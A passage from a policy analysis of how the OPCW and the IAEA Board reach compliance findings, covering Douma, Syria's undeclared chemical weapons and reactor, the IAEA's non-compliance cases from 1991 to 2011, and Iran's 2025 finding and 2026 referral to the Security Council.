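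Whelan's complaint concerned German military toxicologists whom the Mission consulted in June 2018. According to *'Highly Protected'*, Mate's strongly partisan account, which draws on leaked documents, the toxicologists thought the deaths did not fit chlorine poisoning because the victims had apparently collapsed at once, in piles, and had foamed heavily at the mouth. The Mission's public report did not mention this opinion, and Mate quotes an OPCW court filing acknowledging that the report left out information from toxicologists.

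In 2020 the OPCW censured both men for breaching confidentiality. Its Director-General at the time, Fernando Arias, replied that they had seen only part of the evidence and that much of the analysis had taken place after their involvement ended. The Team then investigated Douma and in January 2023 found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian forces had dropped two chlorine cylinders there. It found no evidence that anyone had planted the chemicals. For the building where people died, it relied on tetrachlorophenol, a compound it regarded as a specific marker of chlorine exposure. The Grayzone's *In Douma cover-up, OPCW’s new smoking gun backfires* (2023) objects that the marker came from a single piece of concrete and that the Team did not answer the inspectors' points about toxicology and ballistics. The article is written from the same partisan position as Mate's.

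An employment tribunal has since awarded Whelan damages and told the OPCW to withdraw its decision against him. The tribunal was ruling on how the OPCW had treated an employee, which cannot settle how 43 people died. Some commentators still took the ruling as proof that the attack was fake. *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal's ruling proves them right* (2026) rejects that conclusion and points to abundant evidence that the attack was real.

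The omission still damages the OPCW's case, because the investigators' conclusions rest on the evidence as a whole, and readers cannot judge that evidence if a relevant expert opinion is missing. The Mission could have published the toxicologists' doubts and explained why other evidence outweighed them.

### What has emerged since Assad fell

Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government opened the country to OPCW inspectors. Assad's government had declared 26 sites, and the OPCW had information about more than 100 others, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets, AP (2026) reported.

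Syria's new authorities say the find includes 54 aerial bombs similar to those used in the 2017 Ltamenah attack (Karabacak, 2026, *Syria says Assad-era chemical weapons remnants found*). Assad's government had claimed that by November 2013 it had destroyed all its M4000 bombs or used them up as conventional weapons. If the OPCW confirms that these are M4000s, that claim was false, and the Team was right to doubt it. However, the bombs would not show who flew over Ltamenah, and the claim that they are similar comes from a government with good reason to blame its predecessor.

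Syria's emergencies minister said in November 2026 that the country had also given the OPCW more than 100,000 pages of documents and arranged witness interviews, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Public accounts up to then mention no flight order or confession from these files that would confirm or overturn the findings on Ltamenah or Douma. Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog* reports that 18 suspects, including senior officers, face proceedings before a special court. A trial could test some of the evidence against a higher standard of proof.

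Damascus's cooperation has not changed the Team's standard of proof. In January 2026, the Team again used the "reasonable grounds to believe" standard when it found the Syrian air force responsible for an October 2016 chlorine attack at Kafr Zeita that injured 35 named people, according to The Brussels Times' *OPCW implicates Syrian air force as EU condemns chemical weapon attacks*. This was the Team's first inquiry in which Damascus cooperated, according to Alwakeel News' *تقرير صادم عما ارتكبه الأسد في حماة عام 2016*. The wording of the finding does not show whether the new access made the case stronger than the earlier ones.

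The OPCW's Executive Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026. It decided by consensus, and 67 states sponsored the decision, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*. The 2021 suspension was supposed to last until the Director-General reported that Syria had completed every measure on the Council's list, according to the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025). DW reported that the OPCW instead cited a "significant change in circumstances" since Assad's fall as the reason for restoring them.

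According to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*, the inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs in August 2026, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014, but all the bombs were unfilled. Nineteen of the 26 questions about Syria's original declaration remained open, and the OPCW still did not consider the declaration accurate and complete. In early November an OPCW team found more equipment that had probably served to make or use chemical weapons.

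## How the IAEA Board decided on non-compliance, 1991 to 2011

The IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, decides whether a country has broken its safeguards agreement. Under such an agreement, a state lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear material to check that none of it goes into weapons. Between 1991 and 2011 the Board considered eight suspected breaches and found non-compliance in six. Findlay (2015) studied how the agency handled all eight in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, and notes that the IAEA has dealt with more non-compliance cases than all other multilateral arms control bodies combined.

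### Two routes to a verdict

The older route is Article XII.C of the IAEA's 1957 Statute. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to correct it and reports the matter to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The article uses "shall" for each of these steps, so on a literal reading the Board must report any non-compliance it finds. If the state does not comply within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off technical aid, ask for equipment back or suspend the state's membership rights.

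The second route is paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153, the model text for safeguards agreements under the NPT. It permits but does not require the Board to make the same reports when the agency is "not able to verify" that none of a state's nuclear material has gone into weapons. The Board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. The model text does not use the word "non-compliance".

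Article XII.C requires someone to establish that the state broke a rule, whereas paragraph 19 shifts the burden of proof towards the suspected state. If plutonium is missing from a plant's accounts and the operator cannot explain the gap, inspectors do not have to find the plutonium or a bomb. The IAEA's lawyers also point out that the model agreement gives inspectors the task of detecting diversion to weapons "or for purposes unknown".

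A failure to verify is weak evidence of a weapons programme. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten suspected states is hiding a programme. Those states obstruct inspectors nine times in ten, and innocent states do so three times in ten, because of pride, disorder or military secrecy. Obstruction then raises the probability of a hidden programme from 10% to 25%. If the Board had to think a weapons programme more likely than not, it could not act. Paragraph 19 lets it act anyway, since otherwise a state could avoid every finding by keeping inspectors out.

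The agency may also be unable to verify compliance for reasons that involve no breach. In September 1981 the Director General told the Board that inspectors could no longer rule out diversion at one reactor in India and another in Pakistan, both under older agreements that covered single plants. Pakistan had begun to make its own fuel without inspection. The Director General stressed that he was not reporting a breach, and both governments accepted extra measures.

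Lawyers disagree about whether the IAEA Statute or a state's safeguards agreement governs when the two conflict. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA legal adviser, argues that the agreement does, partly because some states with agreements are not members of the IAEA. Others reply that the Statute binds the Board in every case and that paragraph 19 of the agreement itself refers to Article XII.C of the Statute. John Carlson, a safeguards specialist, suggests as a compromise that Article XII.C apply to unambiguous breaches, such as a refusal to allow inspections, and that paragraph 19 apply also to investigations that end inconclusively.

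Neither text defines non-compliance. The agency's glossary defines it circularly as a "violation by a State of a safeguards agreement". There is no stated standard of proof either. The agency has long held that absolute proof is unattainable and that it must draw "reasonable" inferences from all the available information. In Findlay's reading of the record, the Board has never demanded proof beyond reasonable doubt and has sometimes settled for grounds for suspicion.

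### How the word became political

The Director General used the word "non-compliance" in his reports on Iraq, Romania and North Korea, and few Board members objected. That changed in 2003, after Iran's secret enrichment work came to light. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction and can produce reactor fuel or bomb material. US officials pressed Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, to use the word because they expected it to force the Board to refer Iran to the Security Council.

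ElBaradei asked the agency's lawyers whether he had to. They concluded in November 2003 that he did not, and that "breach" and "failure to comply" meant the same thing. They also concluded that the Board could decide whether to report a state to the Security Council, even after finding it in non-compliance. The staff did not share that legal conclusion with the Board. ElBaradei wrote of Iran's "breaches", and no Director General used the disputed word again in a new case up to 2015.

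This resembles the arrangement at the OPCW, where staff report facts and leave the verdict to states. But the wording of a staff report can still influence the verdict. In November 2003, ElBaradei reported that there was "no evidence" linking Iran's undeclared work to a weapons programme. Findlay thinks he meant "no proof". The difference is large, because suggestive documents can be evidence without proving anything on their own. The US representative accused the agency of dismissing facts it had uncovered itself. Australia's delegation argued that avoiding the word "non-compliance" was a political choice. Findlay disagrees, arguing that the Board has to take responsibility for the verdict and that staff are safer describing what they found.

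### The eight cases

The table follows Findlay's account. Votes are for, against and abstaining.

| Date | State and conduct | Board's wording | Vote | Reported to the Security Council? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1991 | Iraq: secret weapons work with undeclared material | "not complied with its obligations" | 31–1–3 | Yes, though the Council was already handling the case |
| June 1992 | Romania: secretly separated 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985 | "non-compliance by the former regime" | None (chair's statement) | Yes, for information |
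| April 1993 | North Korea: false plutonium declaration, refused access to two sites | "in non-compliance" | 28–2–4 | Yes |
| Early 2004 | Libya: secret enrichment programme, weapon design documents | "constituted non-compliance" | No recorded vote | Yes, for information |
| November 2004 | South Korea: undeclared enrichment and plutonium experiments | "serious concern", no finding | None (chair's summary) | No |
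| Early 2005 | Egypt: undeclared material and facilities | Endorsed the staff's "matter of concern", no finding | None (chair's summary) | No |
| September 2005 | Iran: undeclared enrichment and other nuclear work | "many failures and breaches" that "constitute non-compliance" | 22–1–12 | Not yet |
| February 2006 | Iran: the same case, after it broke IAEA seals | Did not repeat "non-compliance" | 27–3–5 | Yes |
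| June 2011 | Syria: failure to declare a building that was "very likely" a reactor | "non-compliance" | 17–6–11 | Yes |

North Korea's case came closest to the procedure in the Statute. Laboratory analysis showed that the plutonium North Korea declared did not match its account of when it had produced the material. The measured gap was only 60 grams, below the agency's 100-gram threshold for a discrepancy, and staff debated whether to tell the Director General. In February 1993 the Board saw US satellite images of a trench running from a laboratory to an underground waste tank, the first intelligence material anyone had shown it. The agency asked for a special inspection, which goes beyond routine visits and can cover undeclared sites, and North Korea refused. In its April resolution, the Board cited both Article XII.C and paragraph 19, so it did not have to choose between them.

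The consequences of a finding depended mostly on the Security Council. The Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed sanctions only after the country tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. It sanctioned Iran ten months after the Board's referral and did not sanction Syria over its nuclear work.

There is also no set procedure for declaring that a state has returned to compliance. The Board never made such a declaration for Iraq. In 2010 the Director General wrote to the Security Council praising Iraq's cooperation, and the Council then lifted the sanctions that concerned banned weapons.

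Support for findings fell from 31 votes in 1991 to 17 in 2011, which Findlay takes as strong evidence that the Board had become more political. But the evidence of non-compliance also became less direct. Inspectors had sweeping powers in defeated Iraq, whereas the building in Syria had been destroyed before the agency heard of it. A governor who abstained on Syria may have been protecting an ally or may have had honest doubts, and the vote totals don't show which.

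The voting rule also mattered, because abstentions did not count as votes against a resolution. The Syria resolution passed with 17 votes out of 35. The OPCW's Executive Council needs two thirds of all its members to decide a matter of substance. Under that rule, a board of 35 would need 24 votes, and neither the Syrian finding nor the Iranian finding of 2005 would have passed.

### South Korea and Iran

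In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at a state research institute had used lasers in 2000 to make about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium without declaring it. The disclosure accompanied South Korea's first declaration under an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. Inspectors who arrived that month learned of more undeclared work, including plutonium experiments in the early 1980s and a test of a chemical enrichment method between 1979 and 1981. South Korea said the scientists had acted without the government's knowledge.

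ElBaradei reported that South Korea's "failures" were "a matter of serious concern", and credited the country with active cooperation. In November 2004, the Board's chair repeated his concern on its behalf. She added that the quantities had not been significant and that nothing suggested the experiments had continued. The Board passed no resolution.

Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the agency's inspections at the time, thinks South Korea was clearly in non-compliance and that the Board underrated how serious the case was. South Korea eventually cooperated, but it had denied its plutonium experiments in 1999 and refused requests to visit the laser centre in 2002 and 2003. Its August 2004 disclosure also left out some past uranium work.

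Iran's undeclared programme was much larger. In August 2002 an opposition group revealed two secret sites. After months of excuses from Iran, inspectors reached the sites in February 2003, and Iran admitted that one was an enrichment plant and the other a plant for making heavy water, which some reactors use. Inspectors also confirmed that Iran had imported uranium gas, the feedstock for enrichment, without declaring it. ElBaradei concluded in his November 2003 report that Iran had "concealed many aspects of its nuclear activities" and had breached its agreement.

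The Board nevertheless took another 22 months to make a finding. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran, and in November 2004 they promised not to support a referral while Iran suspended enrichment. The Board therefore put off a finding on Iran within days of closing the South Korean case. In August 2005, under a new president, Iran resumed converting uranium. The Board found non-compliance in September, citing "failures and breaches" of the kind ElBaradei had described two years earlier. The evidence of a breach had been sufficient for some time, and Iran's later conduct persuaded enough governments to act on it.

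In September 2005 the Board found Iran in non-compliance but did not report it to the Security Council, although Article XII.C appears to require a report once the Board makes a finding. China and Russia opposed a referral, so the Europeans removed it from their draft. Iran then broke more IAEA seals, and in February 2006 the Board sent the case to the Council. By then, after more than two years of unusually intrusive inspection, Iran had also disclosed a document closer to weapons work, on shaping uranium metal into hemispheres. The Board later took two similar steps, making a second finding against Iran in 2025 and referring the case in 2026.

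### Syria's destroyed building

Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria in September 2007. The United States told the IAEA the following spring that the building had been a nuclear reactor, not yet running and without nuclear material inside. When inspectors made their only visit, in June 2008, Syria had already cleared the ruins and put up a new building. Syria said the destroyed building had been a missile plant, but it produced no documents to support this and would not show inspectors the debris.

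Samples from the site contained particles of chemically processed uranium. Syria claimed they came from Israeli bombs. Israel refused to explain why it had suspected a reactor. Over the next three years Syria blocked further access to the site, so the agency had to work from the samples, satellite images, photographs and information from other governments.

Yukiya Amano, ElBaradei's successor, gave the IAEA's assessment in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (May 2011). The building's features resembled those of a graphite reactor like North Korea's at Yongbyon and did not suit a missile plant. The site had river water for cooling and an electricity supply. Images showed efforts to disguise the building before the attack and to conceal its remains afterwards. The agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have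 declared.

According to the nuclear policy analyst Hibbs (2011), Amano began with US intelligence and accepted its conclusion after finding public data that appeared to support it. This check matters because the United States had an interest in the outcome, but the public data are independent confirmation only if they came from a different source. Yousry Abushady, an agency inspector who had not worked on the Syrian file, disagreed with the conclusion and said a reactor at the site was impossible. Agency sources told Findlay that Abushady got a full hearing before his colleagues overruled him.

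KUNC's *Syria Nuclear Probe Heads to U.N. Security Council* (2011) reported that Amano acknowledged the agency had no "absolute proof" but thought its case solid enough to justify action. The agency's phrase "very likely" ordinarily means something stronger than "more likely than not" and weaker than "beyond reasonable doubt", which puts it near the "clear and convincing" standard. The agency did not present it as a legal threshold, and the Board did not explain why that degree of confidence was enough. The Board's resolution (IAEA, 2011) accepted the agency's conclusion "notwithstanding the loss of information".

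The Board found that Syria had breached its agreement by building a reactor without submitting the design in advance. It did not rely on paragraph 19, although Syria's obstruction might have supported a finding on that basis. The burden of proof therefore stayed with the agency, which had to show what the building was. The resolution described Syria's refusal to cooperate as a matter of "serious concern", not as the breach itself.

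Bruno Pellaud, a former head of IAEA inspections, thought the agency should first have requested a special inspection. If Syria had refused, as North Korea did, the Board would have had a breach it could establish without identifying a demolished building. The United States urged Amano to make the request (Carnegie Endowment, 2011). ElBaradei had earlier rejected the idea because he saw no clear legal basis for it. Findlay finds that reasoning odd, given how much evidence of undeclared activity there was.

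Several Board members questioned the grounds for sending the case to the United Nations, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN*. Russia conceded that Syria might have done something wrong, but argued that a building that no longer existed could not threaten international peace. This is a reasonable argument against punishment, but it does not answer the charge that Syria failed to declare the building. If the Board accepted it as a defence, a state could escape a finding by demolishing the evidence.

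### Selective or proportionate?

Goldschmidt called the South Korean outcome "an unfortunate precedent motivated at least in part by political considerations". There is some evidence for this. US State Department officials did not want a close ally treated the same way as Iran, and South Korea reportedly lobbied in Washington on the same grounds. At the Board, the US ambassador argued that the violation was not worth reporting to the Security Council, while his government was pressing for Iran's referral.

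The opposing view is that the Board was right to weigh the scale of the breach, how far the state had hidden it, and whether the state was helping to correct it. South Korea had made milligrams of material in a laboratory, whereas Iran was building an industrial plant and repeatedly delayed inspectors. Agency staff had found Egypt's undeclared work, some of it up to 40 years old, in published scientific papers, and ElBaradei, himself an Egyptian, attributed the failure to declare it to neglect. If the Board treated all these cases alike, states would have little reason to admit breaches.

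The small scale of South Korea's activities and its cooperation can explain why it was not punished, but not why the Board made no finding of non-compliance. Romania had separated only 100 milligrams of plutonium and reported it voluntarily, and Libya surrendered its whole programme, yet the Board found both non-compliant. It reported both cases to the Security Council "for information" only, a mild option it could also have used for South Korea. Romania's new government, however, was exposing a regime it had replaced, and in 1992 a finding of non-compliance did not yet carry the threat of being treated like Iran. The difference in treatment therefore looks at least partly political.

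That does not weaken the finding against Iran, which had committed extensive breaches and admitted many of the facts. The objection that the Board was selective applies most strongly to its leniency towards South Korea and Egypt. Uneven verdicts still damage the agency's credibility. By 2011, according to the Carnegie Endowment, many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, no longer trusted the agency's staff on verification.

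Goldschmidt proposed treating every special report on a state as a report of non-compliance, unless it said otherwise, and sending it to the Security Council automatically. Findlay objects that this would remove the flexibility that often gets results. When Egypt accused the agency of incompetence in a later dispute over uranium particles, ElBaradei threatened to give the Board a detailed account of Egypt's own failings, and Egypt sent a conciliatory letter within days. Under an automatic rule, he could not have chosen whether to report those failings.

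The Carnegie Endowment's analysis suggested that the Board and staff define non-compliance. Findlay doubts that a definition would settle the ambiguous cases, because governments would argue about how to interpret it. But he agrees with Goldschmidt that the Board should report every breach to the Security Council, at least for information. The Board could then treat a cooperative state gently while still recording its breach.

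## Iran, 2019 to 2026: a finding based on unanswered questions

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance for the second time, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. The first finding, in 2005, concerned nuclear work that Iran had largely admitted. In 2025 Iran denied any undeclared work, and most of the suspected activity was more than 20 years old. The Board found that Iran had breached its obligations by failing to cooperate with the inspectors who were asking about that activity. The Board reported the case to the Security Council 15 months later.

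### Uranium at sites Iran had not declared

In 2019 the IAEA began asking Iran about four places it had never declared as nuclear sites. Inspectors took samples at Turquzabad, a warehouse site in Tehran, in 2019, and at Varamin and Marivan in 2020. Samples from all three contained particles of processed uranium, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (February 2025). The agency did not sample the fourth site, Lavisan-Shian, because bulldozers had levelled it in 2003 and 2004.

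The particles at Varamin were consistent with conversion, the chemical processing that turns uranium ore into material for enrichment. Those at Turquzabad were a mixture of natural uranium, slightly depleted uranium, and low-enriched uranium containing U-236, an isotope that forms in reactors. The agency thought that containers from Varamin had ended up at Turquzabad. But it acknowledged that the work it suspected at Varamin could not explain the enriched and depleted particles, so it could not fully account for where the uranium came from.

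Iran gave its answers in June 2025, in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It described Turquzabad as a district of warehouses for detergents, food, tyres and scrap. Satellite images had shown someone scraping the ground there before the inspectors came, and Iran said this was a tenant tidying the land for the landlord. It said Varamin had produced sodium sulphate until 2004. Iran had told the agency in 2023 that it had "exhausted all its efforts" to find the source of the uranium, but by May 2025 it was blaming sabotage.

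The agency did not consider these answers technically credible. A warehouse and a salt works do not account for processed uranium, and the agency found no trace of sodium sulphate at Varamin. Sabotage could in principle explain the particles, and Iran's enemies have sabotaged its nuclear plants, but Iran reported its clues of sabotage six years after the first samples and promised the supporting documents for later. Sabotage also would not explain what happened to the containers. Iran claimed that workers had dismantled all of them at Turquzabad, while the agency assessed that some had been removed intact in 2018. In August 2023 Iran promised information on where the dismantled containers went, but it had not provided any by February 2025.

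The agency dropped two of its four questions. In 2022 it stopped treating Lavisan-Shian as an outstanding issue because the site was gone, Iran was providing no information, and further effort seemed pointless. In 2023 it did the same for Marivan after Iran gave a possible explanation for the depleted uranium there. Neither decision changed the agency's view of what Iran had done at the sites. A state can therefore get a question closed by answering it or by leaving nothing to investigate.

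### What the May 2025 report established

In November 2024 the Board asked Director General Rafael Grossi for a full assessment of Iran's possible undeclared material. He delivered it on 31 May 2025 as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (IAEA, 2025). The table combines the February report with the summary in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* by Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), who were arguing for a referral to the Security Council.

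| Site | What inspectors found | What the agency assessed | What it could not say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | Nothing, as the site was levelled | In 2003 Iran used uranium metal to make neutron sources, which help start the chain reaction in a bomb | Whether that uranium is used up, mixed with declared stock or still hidden |
| Marivan | Depleted uranium particles | Explosive tests in 2003, four of them with full-scale implosion systems, which compress a bomb's core | Whether a planned test with nuclear material took place |
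| Varamin | Uranium particles consistent with conversion | A secret pilot conversion plant, 1999 to 2003 | Whether Iran built the larger plant it had planned |
| Turquzabad | Natural, depleted and low-enriched uranium particles | Storage of nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment, 2009 to 2018 | Where the containers are now |

The agency regarded the presence of nuclear material at the three sampled sites as proven. Its account of what Iran had done with the material was an assessment that drew on the samples, satellite images, photographs and information from other governments. The agency concluded that three of the sites had belonged to an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that ran until the early 2000s, according to Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025). It did not name the programme, but Albright and colleagues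 identify it as the Amad Plan, Iran's nuclear weapons effort, and complain that the agency failed to connect the four sites to the rest of that effort.

The agency was much more cautious about the present. It had "no credible indications" that such a programme was still under way, a line that Iran quotes, but it could not give an assurance that Iran's nuclear activities were exclusively peaceful. These statements are compatible because an agency that cannot see everything may find no sign of a programme and still be unable to rule one out.

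The report also accused Iran of obtaining the agency's confidential documents, including questions inspectors planned to ask. According to Albright and colleagues, the agency had conclusive evidence of this, but the report did not explain how Iran got the documents. Iran called the accusation slander. If it is true, Iran's answers deserve less weight, because a state that knows the questions in advance can prepare a story to fit them.

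### The resolution of 12 June 2025

The preamble to the Board's resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), recalls five earlier resolutions asking Iran to cooperate and notes the agency's conclusions about the undeclared sites. Thirteen numbered paragraphs follow. In the first two, the Board regrets Iran's failure to cooperate fully and backs the agency's work. The next four contain the verdict and what to do about it:

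- Paragraph 3 finds that Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to give full and timely cooperation over undeclared material and activities constitute non-compliance, in the context of Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute.
- Paragraph 4 finds, under Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement, that the agency is "not able to verify" that no nuclear material has gone into weapons.
- Paragraph 5 finds that the missing assurance about peaceful purposes raises questions within the Security Council's competence.
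- Paragraph 6 leaves the timing and content of the report to the Security Council for later.

Paragraph 7 requires Iran to explain the particles at two sites, disclose where the material or equipment is now, hand over the related documents, and allow access and sampling. Paragraph 8 requires Iran to follow modified Code 3.1, an early-notice rule under which a state must share the design of a new nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build one. Iran says this rule is voluntary, and the agency replies that Iran accepted it in 2003 and cannot drop it on its own. The remaining paragraphs support talks between Iran and the United States, make the documents public, keep the subject on the Board's agenda, and explain how Iran could end the case.

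The Board based its finding of a breach on Iran's conduct since 2019 rather than on the old secret work, although failing to declare nuclear material would also have broken the agreement. The later conduct was much easier to prove, because the agency's own letters and inspection records showed what it had asked and what Iran had answered. The Board did not have to decide what happened at Marivan in 2003 or whether another government's documents were genuine. Pellaud had suggested a similar approach for Syria. The Board did not find in any of the paragraphs that Iran was building a weapon or had diverted material to one.

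The resolution names no standard of proof, and the agency that asked the questions also judged whether the answers were credible. A state that truly did not know how uranium got into a warehouse could therefore be found in breach for failing to explain it, much as Iraq could not prove that it had no weapons. Innocent ignorance is hard to believe in Iran's case, because Iran did not keep its promise about the containers and the sites were cleared. The finding in paragraph 4 requires no wrongdoing, because Article 19 repeats the model agreement's rule on failure to verify.

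### Iran's case against the report

Iran argues in its note to the IAEA that the Board closed the whole subject in December 2015, after Iran and six powers concluded a nuclear deal known as the JCPOA. The Board did end its consideration of Iran's past work then, but inspectors collected the particles in 2019 and 2020, so the decision could not have taken them into account.

Iran also called the evidence forged and said it came from Israel, which it accuses of sabotage and of killing its scientists. Documents from an enemy deserve suspicion. The objection is strongest against the account of explosive tests at Marivan, where Iran says the agency relied on photographs of doubtful origin. It is weak against the uranium evidence, because the agency's own inspectors took the samples.

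A third argument was that Iran was already under exceptionally heavy inspection. In 2024 the agency carried out 493 inspections there, out of 682 in all 32 states that had safeguards agreements but no Additional Protocol in force. It concluded for that year that Iran's declared nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities. Both facts are relevant, but they concern declared material. The Board was asking about undeclared material, and successful inspections at known plants reveal little about whether a secret one exists.

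### Fifteen months from finding to referral

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the day after the finding, and the United States joined before the fighting stopped on 24 June. The agency halted inspections for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement, and withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation.

In the UK Government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the sponsors of the eventual referral, Britain, France, Germany and the United States, say the Board held off in September and November 2025 and again in March and June 2026, each time to give Iran a chance to change course. The same statement calls the report to the Security Council a "mandatory obligation". If so, the Board delayed a report it was obliged to make for over a year in order to press Iran to comply. Article XII.C sets no deadline, so the Board could treat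 the report as compulsory and still choose when to make it.

Diplomacy was probably the main reason for the timing. The June 2025 resolution supported talks between the United States and Iran, and a year later Western officials discussed a referral but left it out of their text, according to JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting* (2026). A referral could also achieve less than in 2006. The UN sanctions that followed the 2006 referral had already returned in 2025, after the nuclear deal collapsed, and Russia and China could veto any new measures.

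Support in the Board grew over this period. In November 2025 the Board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to demand information about Iran's uranium and the bombed sites, according to JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status* (2025). The June 2026 resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), passed by 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions. In it, the Board recalled the old finding and added a newer complaint that the agency had been unable for a year to verify uranium Iran had previously declared. The Board's membership changes every year, so the increase in votes in favor does not prove that any government changed its mind.

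On 9 September 2026 the Board voted for referral by 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger opposed and 8 members abstaining. One member did not vote because it had not paid its dues, according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’*. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) cites a joint statement by Russia, China and Iran that the decision "lacks a legal basis" and politicised a technical matter. The breach the Board reported was still the one from 2025, but, as with Iran's first referral, Iran's later conduct seems to have determined when the Board acted.

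The Security Council met on 27 October, and Grossi asked Iran for immediate access. Observers had seen the referral as largely symbolic because vetoes were likely, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Three weeks later the bombed sites were still closed to inspectors. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the agency had inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr in the preceding quarter.

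### Was access impossible?

Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, told the Board that military strikes had made safe access to the sites "materially impossible". A new war had begun on 28 February 2026, with more attacks on nuclear facilities. Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi argued that Iran's enemies had bombed inspected plants, disrupted the inspections and then used the disruption as a pretext for a resolution.

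This is a serious objection, because if every gap counted against the inspected state, an attacker could create the gap. It applies to the later complaints about access, but not to the 2025 finding, which concerned conduct before the bombing began. The four sponsors answered it in the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), citing the agency's repeated statements that no current technical or nuclear safety reason kept inspectors out. They added that no circumstances could suspend the agreement.

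The stronger reply is that Iran also withheld information it could have provided without a visit. It sent no reports on the nuclear material at the bombed plants. In 2025 it declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, but by September 2026 it had not told the agency exactly where the plant was. Rubble and unexploded bombs cannot explain these omissions, but fear might, since a government under attack has reason to worry that its attackers will use a list of its uranium stores to choose targets. On the day of the first strikes, Iran's foreign minister wrote of "special measures" to protect nuclear materials. Grossi replied that Iran had to declare any transfer.

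Iran's terms for letting inspectors back suggest that access had also become something to bargain with. In August 2025 it proposed that the agency request inspections of undamaged plants case by case, and that the two sides negotiate over damaged ones after Iran had submitted a report, according to the IAEA's September 2025 report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*. By November 2026 Gharibabadi was demanding a permanent end to the war and the fulfilment of Iran's conditions before inspectors could return, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. A state that offers access in return for concessions implies that access is possible, at least once the fighting stops.

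### Cameras, seals and a broken record

The 2025 strikes interrupted the agency's record of Iran's programme, which had been interrupted before. Under the 2015 deal, inspectors had also monitored the workshops that make parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. They used cameras and seals designed to reveal tampering. A modern safeguards camera signs its images digitally, so inspectors can detect an altered or substituted picture. Each seal has unique features that inspectors can compare with their records.

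In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the deal's extra monitoring. Many cameras kept running, but Iran kept the recordings and would release them only in return for sanctions relief. In June 2022, after the Board criticised it over the uranium particles, Iran removed 27 cameras. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (May 2025) reports that the agency lost continuity of knowledge, its unbroken monitoring record, about centrifuge production as a result. Iran replies that the monitoring was voluntary and that it had continued it for a year without getting anything in return. Even if Iran had every right to stop recording, nobody can now reconstruct what the cameras would have recorded.

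These cameras are the closest precedent for signed activity logs. A digital signature cannot make the host hand over a recording or keep the camera running. Suppose a workshop can make 100 centrifuges a month, and inspectors have perfect footage of two years but none of the next three. They would know the total at the start of the gap, but by the end the workshop could have made anywhere from zero to 3,600 more.

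How much a gap matters also depends on who chooses it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a government is cheating, that cheating takes one month of secret work, and that an authentic record covers 11 months of the year and shows nothing wrong. If the missing month is random, the clean record lowers the probability of cheating to about 8%. If a cheating government knows which month will go unrecorded and can do its secret work then, its record will be as clean as an innocent government's, and the probability stays at 50%.

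A seal can also preserve a false declaration. The agency could not account for some uranium from metal-making experiments that Iran carried out at its Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory between 1995 and 2000. Iran objected that none could be missing, because the material had been under the agency's seal since 2003. But when inspectors checked the material in 2022, as Iran dissolved it at another plant, the waste contained less uranium than Iran had declared in 2003 and 2004. The agency ruled out measurement error, although Iran disputes its figures. An intact seal shows that nobody opened the container after 2003, but not that the declared amount was correct.

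The strikes then interrupted the agency's record of Iran's most sensitive material. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60% when inspectors left. That is enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The agency aims to check such material every month, but by November 2026 it had not seen this stockpile for about 18 months.

Inspectors can at least weigh uranium again. If they one day find all 440.9 kilograms, the gap will matter much less, but if they find only 400, Iran could say that bombs destroyed or buried the rest, and the agency would struggle to disprove it. Past activity is harder to reconstruct than the size of a stockpile. A signed activity log would mainly record activity, and many computing jobs leave nothing that inspectors could weigh or count later.

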